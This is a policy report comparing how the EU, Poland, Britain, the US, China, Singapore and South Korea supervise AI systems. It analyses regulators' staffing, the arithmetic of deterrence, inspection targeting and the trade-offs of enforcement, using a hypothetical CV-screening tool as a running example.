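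### What the 2026 amendment moved to the AI Office

The European Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment (text on EUR-Lex) makes the AI Office solely responsible for products whose developer also made the underlying model, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Companies in the same corporate group count as one developer.

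Who supervises a hiring tool therefore depends on who made it and where people use it:

- **An independent firm builds the tool on another company's model.** A national authority supervises it, as with the CV tool.
- **A frontier developer or its subsidiary builds the tool on the developer's own model.** The AI Office supervises the developer, but a national authority still supervises the supermarket that uses the tool.
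- **The tool is part of LinkedIn, which the EU has designated as a very large platform.** The AI Office supervises the tool's provider, whoever made the model.

The amendment's preamble gives two reasons for the change: the need for coherence and the reach of these systems. The change also makes practical sense, because officials who have already examined a model can more easily tell whether a fault comes from the model or from the product around it. National authorities remain responsible for some systems even when one company made both the model and the product, including those in critical infrastructure, courts and products such as lifts, where specialist regulators already have a role.

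The new boundary creates extra work. A national authority that has suspicions about a system the AI Office supervises can ask the office to step in, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. For large platforms, the preamble makes the risk assessments and yearly audits under the Digital Services Act the starting point. But it lets the Commission use information gathered under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office may therefore have to request documents that colleagues in the same department already hold.

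The amendment also makes the Commission responsible for any outside assessment that systems supervised by the AI Office need before sale. The Commission must delegate the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. Since the provider applies to the Commission, it apparently can't shop around for a lenient assessor. Such shopping around was one of the problems the Gujarat trial addressed.

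### Poland's single commission

Most EU countries have divided their national duties among existing regulators. *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a policy brief from the Berlin think tank interface, found that 17 of the 19 countries that had chosen or proposed a design by early 2026 did so, and that France planned to involve 14 bodies. Lithuania gave the whole job to its communications regulator. Only Poland created a new institution as its sole market surveillance authority, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI in Polish).

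The Polish digital ministry argued that the country had too few AI specialists to staff separate regulators, which would compete to hire the same people. It wanted an independent agency, but the finance ministry objected to the cost. The government settled on a cheaper version in which the digital ministry houses and pays the commission's staff. The February 2026 draft of the law also gave authority over personnel to the ministry's director general rather than the commission's chair.

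The law protects the commission's decisions. Parliament appoints the chair for five years, and companies can appeal to a specialised court in Warsaw. But a chair who wants to investigate something awkward for the ministry must rely on the ministry's employees to do it. The first chair, Pamela Krzypkowska, was a department director at the ministry in October 2025, according to *Sejm* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. Her career there gives her useful knowledge and is not evidence of interference, but it makes the commission's early decisions about public bodies worth watching.

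Poland's approach helps applicants and companies by making it clear where to go. A business can pay 150 złoty (about €35) for an opinion on how the rules apply to its planned system, according to Dudkowiak's *Poland's AI Act Enforcement Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. The opinion binds Polish state authorities, but presumably not a German authority that reads the Act differently. The commission will also keep a public register of AI systems that have led to penalties, which a supermarket could check before buying a CV tool.

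A single regulator has to learn about hospitals, banks, schools and police forces. As an example from financial supervision, interface cites Norway, which tried using the same examiners for banks and insurers but lost more in specialised knowledge than it gained in consistency. Poland has tried to avoid losing expertise by giving seats on the commission to the regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms. None of the four specialises in medicine or employment, so the commission will need other help with the CV tool. It can consult an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, but the members are unpaid and it doesn't have to follow their advice.

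Building an institution also takes time. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Parliament adopted draft Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a revised draft of the law dates from February 2025, and parliament adopted the law in July 2026, eleven months after the EU's deadline for naming authorities. Parliament appointed Krzypkowska on 18 September, and complaints were already arriving by the end of the month, as Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026) reports. The rules on inspections and fines took effect on 28 October. KRiBSI has since announced its first meeting on its website.

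Before her appointment, Krzypkowska said the first inspections would cover systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs (Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026)). Both suit a new regulator because EU law bans most such systems, so inspectors can judge them without a finished standard. Polskie Radio's *Poland to launch AI testing 'sandbox'* (2026) reports that the commission will also run a sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies can test systems without risking penalties.

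Researchers don't agree on which countries count as centralised. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) classes eight of 30 European countries as centralised, including Spain and Germany but not Poland or Lithuania. However, interface classes Spain as dispersed because seven bodies there share the work. The difference seems to depend on whether "centralised" means having a strong lead agency or a single agency with all the powers. A country can have a lead agency and still divide the powers. Ireland, for example, has 13 authorities and planned a central AI office to coordinate them and lend them technical experts. This design may be better for countries whose regulators know their industries well but have few people who can test a model. National authorities can also call on the EU's scientific panel, which *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) describes as a pool of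 up to 60 experts.

### Britain's regulators and its assurance market

Britain has no general AI law and no AI regulator. Since 2023 the government has asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, in their own fields. It reasons that the harm a system can do depends on where people use it, and that financial and medical regulators already understand banks and hospitals. But no regulator covers some questions. If a British supermarket used the CV tool, the data protection regulator could examine how it handles personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could act on discrimination, but neither is responsible for checking whether the tool recognises good applicants.

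The British government hopes that private firms will do much of the checking. It estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance and together contributed about £1 billion a year to the economy. Only 84 of them specialised in it. In September 2025 the government published a plan to improve the quality of this market. It considered accrediting the firms or certifying their methods, but judged that the underlying standards weren't ready, so it chose to start with the people who do the work. A group of professional and industry bodies will write a voluntary code of ethics, list the skills an assessor needs, and recommend what information clients should hand over. The plan also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

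Starting with skills is sensible, because accrediting auditors against a poor standard would only make weak audits look respectable. But the plan improves the supply of auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, so a software firm that suspects its tool is biased can choose not to have it audited. The government could create some demand by refusing to buy unaudited tools for its own departments.

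Britain still seems unlikely to pass a dedicated AI law soon. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on human control of AI, incident disclosure and independent checks. He plans to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and has indicated that such principles should come before a British bill. An international agreement would suit Britain because most of the leading models come from abroad. In the meantime, AISI will keep relying on developers' consent.

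### State laws and federal promises in the United States

In the United States, federal bodies rely on agreements such as the White House accord, and state and local governments have written binding rules on particular problems, largely because Congress has not passed a general AI law. For example, California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from frontier models, and New York City has a law on hiring software.

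In May 2024 Colorado passed a broader act, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to guard against discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and lending, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Deployers would have had to assess their systems regularly but could have done so themselves. Businesses objected that the act was vague and costly, and the legislature postponed it to June 2026. In April 2026 the developer xAI sued the state, arguing that the act violated its freedom of speech, and the US Justice Department took xAI's side. In May the legislature replaced the act with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system helps to make an important decision about them, and explain unfavourable results, but will not have to assess the system for discrimination.

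New York State's RAISE Act, which covers frontier developers, takes effect on the same day. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The act also creates an office to oversee developers within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising large companies. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

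Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to consider withholding some funds from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so they remain in force unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

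A pending bipartisan House bill on frontier models would create one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risks, according to Simmons & Simmons. Its sponsors want to spare developers from having to follow different rules in each state. That aim is reasonable for frontier models, because developers don't build a separate one for each state. The bill would also go further than SB 53 by making audits compulsory. But a national law on catastrophic risk wouldn't help a rejected job applicant, so it would be a poor reason to set aside state laws on hiring.

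### Approval before release in China

China requires more of the work to be done before release than any other jurisdiction in the table. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to assess the service's security and file the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials review the application and can test the service themselves. This is legally a filing, but it works like a licence in practice because the company can't launch the service until officials accept it. An older rule requires companies to register the algorithms behind many recommendation and content-generating services, and the register has several thousand entries.

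A national standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer. Without this last limit, a service could pass by refusing everything.

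European law still lacks definite pass marks like these for high-risk systems. Such marks let a company know before it applies whether it is likely to succeed, and let officials process many applications. The Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. But it doesn't publish the test results or say how many applications it rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether the review screens out dangerous services. Much of the test also concerns political speech, and a service could pass by censoring criticism of the government while giving bad medical advice.

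China's rules focus on services for the public, so a CV tool used only by a supermarket's recruiters would probably not need a generative AI filing. A developer that publishes a model's weights without running a service may not need one either. This gap is odd because China produces many of the best open-weight models, and nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

### Singapore's pilots and South Korea's grace period

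Singapore has focused on learning how to test AI before deciding what to require. Its government launched the testing toolkit AI Verify in 2022 and later added Moonshot, a toolkit for language models. Companies can download both for free and run them on their own systems. In 2025 the non-profit foundation that manages these tools paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI, including hospitals and banks, with 16 specialist testing firms.

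In the pilot, standard benchmarks rarely matched the risks of a particular product, so the partners spent much of their time deciding what to test. Few deployers had suitable test data, so the testers often had to create it. Checking only the final answer could miss faults in earlier steps, just as testing only the CV tool's score could miss the text scrambled by its PDF converter. Using another AI model to grade the answers made large tests affordable, but people had to check the grades.

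The published results are more about methods than about how many products failed, so they can't show whether the participants' systems were safe. The organisations also volunteered, and a hospital that offers its software for testing is probably more careful than most. The pilot provides stronger evidence that outsiders can test finished products at reasonable cost than that companies will allow it.

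Singapore has taken the same approach to transparency. In July 2026 it published voluntary guidelines for an "info card" on chatbots, which Simmons & Simmons compare to a medicine label. The card covers what the chatbot can do, how reliable it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem. Several organisations have said they will follow the guidelines within 6 to 12 months.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and health care, as well as generative AI and the most powerful models. Operators of high-impact systems must manage risks, explain results where possible and keep a human in charge. The act only asks them to try to assess a system's effect on people's rights, or to have it certified, but public bodies must give preference to products that have been assessed. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised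 not to impose fines for at least a year, and to investigate during that time only in serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights violations.

The grace period lets companies ask questions without fear of penalties and gives lawmakers time to fix mistakes. For example, the act gives every AI business the same duty to label AI-made content, which suits neither a model's developer nor the maker of an app built on it. A bill introduced in July 2026 would instead require developers to add machine-readable marks and app makers to add visible labels. Even after the grace period, the largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, so a big company may worry more about its reputation or an order to change its product. The ministry and Poland's commission must also promote the AI industry, which may make them hesitate to penalise its leading companies.

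### Checks before or after release

A check before release can prevent harm, but inspectors have to guess how people will use the product. It also delays good changes along with bad ones. If the maker of the CV tool had to wait two months for approval of every new version, applicants would wait two months for a correction that stopped the tool from penalising foreign names. After release, inspectors can see how people actually use the product, but some people have already suffered by the time an inspector arrives.

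How easily a company can undo a release should affect the choice. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. A company cannot withdraw a model whose weights people have downloaded, so the case for examining dangerous skills before release is much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A CV-screening tool lies in between, because the software firm can switch it off, but by then most of the jobs it wrongly denied people will have gone to someone else.

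The EU requires checks on high-risk systems both before and after sale, but providers usually do the first check themselves. This places a heavy burden on the inspectors who monitor systems after sale. A country that lets companies assess themselves needs strong market surveillance, perhaps more than a country that reviews every product before sale.

### What voluntary schemes learn and whom they miss

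Voluntary schemes can improve faster because their rules don't have to be right the first time. A testing firm in Singapore can drop a bad metric the following week. New York City wrote its impact ratio formula into binding rules in 2023, and employers must still follow it despite flaws researchers have found. The EU asked for standards in 2023, and most are unfinished. Companies may also be more open when a bad result can't lead to a fine, as the British data protection regulator found when it audited recruitment tools by consent.

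The drawback of voluntary testing is that careful companies are more likely to volunteer. Suppose 100 firms sell CV tools and 20 of the tools have a serious fault. Half of the 80 firms with sound tools volunteer, but only 2 of the 20 with faulty ones do. The testers examine 42 tools and find 2 faulty, or about 5%, when the true share is 20%. A regulator that compelled 20 randomly chosen firms to take part would expect to find 4 faulty tools, twice as many with fewer than half the tests. It would also get an unbiased estimate of how common the fault is. Recruiting more volunteers would not remove the bias as long as careful firms were still more likely to volunteer.

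A mandatory audit scheme reaches the firms that most need checking only if the regulator, not the firm, decides who takes part. New York City's audits are mandatory, but employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so in practice those that most need checking can stay out, much as they could under a voluntary scheme.

The two approaches can work in sequence, with a voluntary scheme helping to develop a test that the law later requires. Singapore is doing this in cybersecurity. Its Cyber Trust mark began as a voluntary certificate, but organisations that run critical computer systems will have to reach the highest of its five levels under a code that the government expected to issue in late 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons. Britain and Singapore could do the same for AI, starting with the uses for which their pilots have produced reliable tests. A government that takes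 this route needs to set a date in advance for deciding whether to make the tests mandatory, because companies that are comfortable with a voluntary scheme can always argue that the tests aren't ready.

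## Whether regulators have the capacity to enforce

A government that makes tests mandatory needs people to check that companies run them. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would do this under the AI Act, and most missed the deadline. Those that met it still have to find staff who can examine an AI system.

### Counting the authorities

By March 2026, only eight of the 27 EU countries had a contact point on the European Commission's list, according to Marcelin. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as still awaiting a final decision by their governments.

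The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks how countries apply the Act, published a slightly better count on 17 June. Nine countries had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves notified bodies. Twelve had named one of the two or proposed a law, and six (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had named neither. Poland, then among the twelve, has since passed its law.

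These figures are open to dispute. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because a Danish law named three authorities in 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (August 2026) reported that Denmark still had no national supervisor and no route for complaints. The two accounts may differ because the 2025 law covers only some of the Act's rules. Cabas Arráiz found 41 market surveillance authorities in 30 European countries in September, and judged only Bulgaria and Iceland to have no defined structure. That survey is more generous than the institute's count, since it includes Belgium's telecoms regulator, which the institute described only as expected to take on the role.

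CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a far higher number. The law firm counted the bodies that already police products under EU law, in 38 categories from toys to fertilisers, and added 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. Its total includes Greece's recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira, which will seldom deal with a high-risk AI system. The Commission's own list contradicts CMS's claim that every country had notified its AI authorities. In principle, each body can demand source code within its own field, but CMS doubts that most could interpret it.

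The Commission can open infringement proceedings against late countries. During the negotiations on the 2026 amendment, Germany suggested extending the deadline or pausing before any such case, and Ireland wanted ministers to consider the idea, according to a Council of the EU document. The delay matters less for the rules on high-risk systems, which start to apply in December 2027, than for the bans and transparency rules that already apply.

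### Staff and money

The AI Office had over 140 staff in mid-2026, but only about 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts what seems to be the same unit at 36. On 31 July the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Forkast expects about 40 contract staff to bring the office's total to roughly 165, though 140 plus 40 would be about 180. The office had sought 53 more people in November 2025 (MLex, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

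The EU AI Office's total headcount overstates its number of enforcers. An earlier article in the European Business Review was critical that staff also handled international coordination and projects on AI for the public good. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* lists more than 100 responsibilities for the office. It attributes the difficulty in filling posts to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to recruit from every member state.

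| Body | Staff | Money | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Over 140 in mid-2026 | €46.5 million at the start | Much of its work is not enforcement |
| Poland's AI commission | 70 planned by 2027 | About €6.2 million a year | Covers nearly every kind of AI system |
| Spain's AI agency | About 30 in mid-2025 | No comparable figure | Shares the work with six other bodies |
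| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff | £120 million announced in October 2026 | Tests models but cannot punish anyone |
| UK data protection regulator | About 1,000 | About £66 million in fees in 2023–24 | Covers all use of personal data |
| US Federal Trade Commission | About 1,300 in 2024 | About $426 million in 2024 | Covers mergers, fraud and privacy across the economy |

Poland's government cut the planned staff of its commission from 100 to 70 and its ten-year budget from about €105 million to €65 million, according to interface. The commission would still have more than twice as many staff as Spain's agency had in 2025. The British and American regulators are much larger, but they also have other work, so an FTC lawyer who is questioning a frontier developer can't spend that time on, for example, a case about fake pharmacies.

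The AI Office's safety unit has 36 people. In a pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research placed six people at the company for four months. If the unit did only assessments of that size, and nobody wrote guidance, read incident reports or answered lawyers' letters, it could complete 18 a year. The office sent requests to more than 30 companies in its first month with formal powers, so even then it would have to choose carefully which ones to assess.

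The 2026 amendment also gave the office more products to supervise. The European Parliament notes a commitment that the Commission will give the office "adequate" resources, without stating an amount. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks want 160 enforcement staff by 2030. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's own party, said in an interview that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

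### The arithmetic of inspection

A simple calculation shows how staff numbers affect a company's incentives. All the figures in it are illustrative. Suppose a national authority has 20 inspectors who each work 200 days a year, and one audit takes 40 working days. The authority can complete

20 × 200 / 40 = 100 audits a year

If 2,000 high-risk systems are on sale in the country, the authority will audit each one every 20 years on average, so a system has a 5% chance of an audit in any year. Suppose also that an audit finds half of all violations and that each discovery leads to a fine of €15 million. The expected yearly penalty for a firm that breaks the law is

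0.05 × 0.5 × €15 million = €375,000

A firm that skips the required tests and saves €500,000 a year would save more than it could expect to pay in penalties. It would also have a 78% chance of going ten years without an inspector finding the violation. To make the expected penalty equal the saving, the authority would need to carry out 133 audits a year, which would take about 27 inspectors.

| Change to the example | Expected yearly penalty |
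|---|---|
| None | €375,000 |
| 40 inspectors | €750,000 |
| Audits take 20 days and still find half of violations | €750,000 |
| Audits take 20 days but find only a quarter | €375,000 |
| Audits find 90% of violations | €675,000 |
| The fine is €30 million | €750,000 |
| Half of all fines fail on appeal or go unpaid | €187,500 |
| The firm pays five years later (discounted at 8% a year) | About €255,000 |
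| All audits go to the 500 riskiest systems | €1.5 million for those, nothing for the other 1,500 |

Because the formula multiplies its terms, doubling any one of them doubles the result. Legislators can raise the maximum fine without hiring anybody, and the economist Gary Becker made a similar argument for higher fines in 1968. But officials and judges hesitate to impose an enormous fine for a moderate offence, and criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. Speeding up audits is also not worthwhile if inspectors save time by skipping the tests that find problems.

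Most makers of CV tools face a maximum fine far below €15 million, because the Act caps fines on small and medium-sized firms at that amount or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. A software firm with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. At the same audit rate, its expected yearly penalty is €7,500, far less than proper testing costs.

### What the calculation leaves out

Many small firms will comply even though the expected fine alone would persuade almost none of them, because they could also lose sales. If the authority took the CV tool off the market for six months, the same firm could lose €5 million in sales. With a 2.5% yearly chance of discovery, the expected loss is €125,000 a year, almost 17 times the expected fine. A small firm with one product therefore has good reason to fear a withdrawal order more than a fine, while a company with hundreds of products may fear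 the fine more.

Publicity can also deter firms that the authority never visits. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases that the US workplace safety agency issued about employers with large fines. Nearby employers in the same industry broke fewer rules afterwards, and the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. Johnson's evidence suggests employers feared trouble with their own workers. Employers who buy a CV tool might worry about lawsuits, but a consumer chatbot's users may not care about a missing technical document.

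Honest mistakes are harder to deter. A firm that believes its tool treats people the same whatever their names will not change it just because the fine has doubled. The firm needs a clear standard and a cheap way to test the tool against it.

Inspections also help directly, because they lead to repairs whether or not anyone is fined. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied an American programme that chose some workplaces for inspection at random, and found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. An audit that gets the maker of a CV tool to fix its PDF converter would similarly help every later applicant. The deterrence formula is therefore useful for comparing enforcement options, but it cannot predict how many firms will comply.

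### Sanctions and their use so far

Under the AI Act, a national authority can order the software firm to correct its tool, restrict its use, or withdraw or recall it. A withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall applies to copies already in use, so the supermarket would have to switch the tool off. Companies can also face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for banned practices. For general-purpose models, the Commission can require similar measures or accept a developer's binding promise to fix a serious risk. These powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

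The Commission has so far relied on requests for information, and in late November 2026 it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter from three civil society groups, supported by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also want the EU to be able to check what developers report about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act took two years of investigation, so four months is too short to conclude that it will never go further.

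Regulators have punished AI companies under older laws, and these cases are better evidence of which sanctions work. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. ChatGPT returned four weeks later with a clearer privacy notice, an age check and a form for people who did not want their data used for training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, about twenty months after the restriction had led to these changes, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court.

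Fines have achieved even less against Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. Between 2022 and 2024, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview has no office in the EU, so regulators had little there to seize, and it rejected the Dutch authority's jurisdiction. A developer that earns billions from European customers would find it much harder to ignore such fines.

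American regulators have sometimes acted against the technology itself. In 2021 the FTC made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023 it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The most drastic measure against a frontier developer remains the Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026.

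### The slow start of data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, allowed large fines but relied on an understaffed regulator. Ireland's data protection authority supervised most of the big American technology companies because they had their European headquarters there, and it had about 110 staff at the end of 2018. It first fined one of them in December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000. Campaigners had complained about Facebook and Instagram on the day the law took effect, and the authority fined their owner, Meta, €390 million over those complaints in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

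Enforcement eventually became much tougher. Other countries' authorities pressed Ireland to go further, and in 2021 they made it raise a planned fine on WhatsApp from at most €50 million to €225 million. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, by which time the Irish authority had roughly doubled its staff. But it has collected only a small fraction of its fines, because companies appeal the large ones and don't have to pay until a court confirms them.

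France acted sooner, fining Google €50 million in January 2019, eight months after the law took effect. It could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions. This suggests that part of the delay came from routing so many cases through one small authority, and not just from the difficulty of the cases. The AI Act avoids some of this delay, because any national authority can act against a CV tool in its own country and the AI Office can examine a frontier model without waiting for Ireland. But the office could become a similar bottleneck, since no other authority may fine a model's developer if the office is too busy.

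### Choosing whom to inspect

An authority that cannot inspect every system can focus on those most likely to break the law. Suppose, again for illustration, that 200 of the 2,000 systems are noncompliant. A hundred random audits would reach about 10 of them and, since an audit finds half of violations, catch about 5. If the authority can identify a riskier quarter of the market that contains half of the noncompliant systems, 100 audits there would reach about 20 and catch about 10.

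Inspectors can achieve more by choosing their targets well. Johnson and colleagues estimated that the American workplace safety agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where inspections would help most. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan reported a separate experiment on government inspections, rather than private audits, of factories in Gujarat. They estimated that inspections targeted by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

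The main difficulty with risk-based selection is getting the data. The American agency had years of injury records, and Gujarat's officials knew which factories were dirty, but the EU's database of AI systems will hold no error rates. Using a poor risk score, regulators could send every inspector to the largest firms because they file the most paperwork, and miss a small firm that looks safe because it reports nothing.

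Random checks guard against this, since no firm can be sure it will escape inspection. If the authority in the example kept 20 of its 100 audits for random checks across the whole market, it would expect to catch 9 offenders instead of 10, but it would learn whether its risk scores were missing offenders. At 20 random audits a year, it would need several years to produce a useful estimate. Reserving one or two random audits for the smallest firms would be fairer to them than inspecting none and then making an example of the first that attracts a complaint.

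An authority can use complaints to decide where to look, even without statistics. McNeil reports that the Commission launched a compliance tool for AI users and a whistleblower tool for workers when its powers began. But handling complaints takes staff time. If 4,000 people complained in a year and each complaint took half a day, half of the 20 inspectors would do nothing else. AI Founders predicts that enforcement will mostly follow complaints in the short term, so companies with observant users would face more scrutiny than those whose victims never learn that a machine rejected them. New York's agency received few complaints about hiring software partly for this reason.

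### Adding money, experts and machines

Fees from industry would let an authority grow without waiting for more money from a finance ministry. Poland's budget comes to about €89,000 a year per planned post. At that rate, a yearly fee of €1,000 on each of the 2,000 systems in the example would pay for 22 more people, doubling the team. Britain already funds its data protection regulator this way, with yearly fees that in 2025 ranged from £52 for the smallest organisations to £3,763 for the largest.

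A flat fee is hardest on small firms, while a fee that rises with turnover makes the regulator depend on a few very large ones and can lead to litigation. The Digital Services Act charges very large platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. In 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set Meta's and TikTok's fees because the Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to set the calculation method. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected the error.

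Money does not solve the shortage of skilled staff. Regulators everywhere struggle to keep people whose skills companies want. A study of financial supervision cited by interface found this long before AI companies began competing for them. Sharing experts through the EU's scientific panel helps small countries most, although the Act allows the EU to charge for the panel's support. But countries will tend to need the same experts at the same time. If a popular model has a serious fault, 27 authorities may all ask for the panel's few specialists in that fault during the same week, and some of those specialists may have worked for the developer.

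Automated monitoring can cover far more systems than people can. An authority could write a program that sends pairs of CVs to every hiring tool it can buy access to, or checks whether chatbots tell users they are machines. Suppose such a test flags 90% of 200 offending systems and wrongly flags 5% of 1,800 sound ones. It would produce 270 warnings, two-thirds of them correct. If inspectors audited 100 of the flagged systems, and each audit of an offender had a 50% chance of detecting the offence, they would catch about 33 offenders, compared with 5 from 100 random audits.

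If the test worked that well, the gain would be the largest from any method here. But the authority may not have the engineers to build it, and it measures only what a program can measure from outside. Firms can also learn to recognise the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions only during them. An authority would therefore have to keep changing the CVs and accounts it uses for testing, and send people to check some of the systems that passed.

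Private auditors could in theory examine all 2,000 systems every year at the companies' expense. The authority would then have to monitor the auditors, because the Gujarat audit trial showed how readily auditors report what their clients want. If inspectors re-checked one audit in ten and spent ten days on each, they would need 2,000 working days, or half of the team's time. This may still be worthwhile, since every system would get some outside examination. The other ten inspectors would have to handle everything else, including complaints, appeals and challenges from auditors who lose their licences.

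### The case for lighter enforcement

Some lawyers and companies argue that the number of inspectors is a poor measure of enforcement because most regulation works without inspections. Large companies hire compliance staff, rewrite contracts and change products when a law takes effect, well before any regulator contacts them. Their customers may also demand proof that a tool complies. A supermarket that refuses to buy a CV tool without the required documents, for example, does some of the checking that the regulator would otherwise have to do.

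The GDPR offers some support for this view. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology companies that collected data through them. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors from the EU, although no authority had yet fined anyone under it. But by the end of 2018, the number had returned to its earlier level. Website owners had prepared for enforcement, then apparently went back to their earlier practices when they saw that it was slow.

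The same study found that the law harmed competition. Websites mostly dropped smaller technology suppliers, which made the market about 17% more concentrated in that first week and benefited Google, among others. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) estimated that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and halved the launch of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have collected data they should not have had, but others were presumably useful and harmless.

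The AI Act could have similar effects because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a firm without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is 2% to 3% of annual turnover for a firm that turns over €10 million, but a negligible share for a frontier developer. Members of the European Parliament argued for lighter AI Act duties on products that other EU safety laws already cover, which would at least reduce duplicate compliance work for their makers.

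These are good arguments for simpler duties but weaker ones for less enforcement. An honest small firm pays €300,000 for its quality system whether or not it is inspected, and without inspections a rival can avoid that cost and undercut it. Inspections need not do much damage. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that random workplace inspections in California reduced injuries by 9.4% with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. However, those inspections are much shorter than a 40-day audit of an AI system, so a small software firm could reasonably ask for a shorter first visit and a chance to correct an honest mistake before any fine.
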